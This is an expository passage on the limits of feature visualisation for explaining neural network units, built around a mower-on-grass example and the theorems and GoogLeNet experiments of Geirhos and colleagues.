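A perfect search gives the same explanation for both units. The strongest response is 0.8, to a mower on grass, and the weakest is 0.2, to bare ground alone. The reader can't tell from this whether the response to a mower on bare ground will be 0.7 or 0.3. This ambiguity doesn't come from a generator, and each visualisation correctly shows what excites its unit most.

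The explanation leaves the function undetermined because it provides only two equations for three unknowns:

a + c = 0.8

b + c = 0.2

Unit A satisfies the two equations with c = 0.3 and Unit B with c = 0.7, and any c between 0.2 and 0.8 would fit the same peak and dip. With only one input, there would be two unknowns, so the two equations would determine the function completely.

A real photograph could supply the missing equation. If a photograph of a mower on bare ground gives 0.7, then a + b + c = 0.7, so c = 0.3, which identifies Unit A. With a real classifier, a few photographs can show whether grass matters in photographs like those we tested, as in the experiments that replace grass with gravel. They can't determine the classifier's behaviour on every image, because it isn't a weighted sum of two inputs.

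A different search could also help in this simple case. If the inputs could take any value and the search limited only their overall length, the best input would have x₁ and x₂ in the ratio a to b. The search would then change mainly the mower for Unit A and mainly the ground for Unit B. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty during the search might therefore make weighted sums predictable. This doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because how a network behaves at one input may not show how it behaves at others.

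### Why people can still predict activations

The theorems concern the worst case, so they are consistent with the experiment in which people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images. A person's way of reading an image can work very well for one unit even though it would fail for another unit with the same visualisation.

The participants' task was also easier than the problem in the second theorem. They compared two photographs, one chosen for its very high activation and the other for its very low activation, rather than judging an arbitrary image. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, as we might expect if synthetic images reveal little about intermediate activations.

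People probably succeed because they make assumptions that aren't in the table. For example, they expect a unit that responds to one picture of fur to respond to others. Networks learn from photographs and labels that reflect human categories, so this expectation may often be right. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions they didn't consider might allow better predictions.

The observer has no known way to tell in advance whether a unit is one of the well-matched ones. Geirhos and colleagues argue that someone who does well above chance on some units must do well below chance on others. Their second theorem guarantees only that a unit exists on which the observer will misjudge at least one input. It doesn't show that most of their answers for that unit will be wrong, or that training would ever produce such a unit.

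Nobody yet knows how often training produces misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why a network couldn't learn them. They also accept that the training data could make such functions more or less likely. A mathematical answer would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to produce. For now, experiments on a particular kind of network are the better guide to how often people will be misled, while the theorems show why success on some units doesn't guarantee success on others.

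Photographs helped more than synthetic images, possibly because the two take different routes through GoogLeNet, as Geirhos and colleagues suggest. This explanation is plausible, but they measured the routes for class images, whereas the prediction experiments used hidden units.

### Are simpler units easier to predict?

The theory suggests that people should find units easier to predict the closer the units are to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with 84 units of GoogLeNet, using the human accuracy scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected with synthetic images. For each unit, they started from 20 strongly activating photographs and ran the search for 512 steps. At each step they measured how much the gradient had changed direction, because the gradient of a perfectly linear unit would always point the same way.

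Units whose gradients turned less at the start of the search were somewhat easier for people to predict (r = −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation is weak, and it shrank when the researchers included later steps. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, did not correlate with human accuracy (r = 0.02, p = 0.86). Testing several measures and path lengths makes a chance correlation more likely, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

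The results for robust networks also fit the theory loosely. Robust training tends to limit how fast a network's output can change, which corresponds to a smaller L in the table. People did better with synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one. But robust training also changes other things, such as which features the network learns.

Robustness alone also doesn't make the visualisations trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues altered a robust ResNet-50 so that the visualisations of all the units in one layer became nearly identical, while its accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

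### Top-activating photographs have the same limit

Photographs did better than synthetic images in most of these experiments, but Geirhos and colleagues note that their proofs extend to explanations based on photographs too. Nine top-activating photographs show only that a unit responds strongly to those images. Two units can respond identically to all nine but very differently to other photographs, even similar-looking ones. They note that this is possible for simple piecewise linear functions.

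For example, if we had many photographs of mowers on grass and only a few of mowers on bare ground or of empty lawns, the top nine for both unit A and unit B would all show mowers on grass. The photographs would be real and the activations correct, but we couldn't tell which unit we were looking at. To find out, we would need photographs of mowers on bare ground or of empty lawns.
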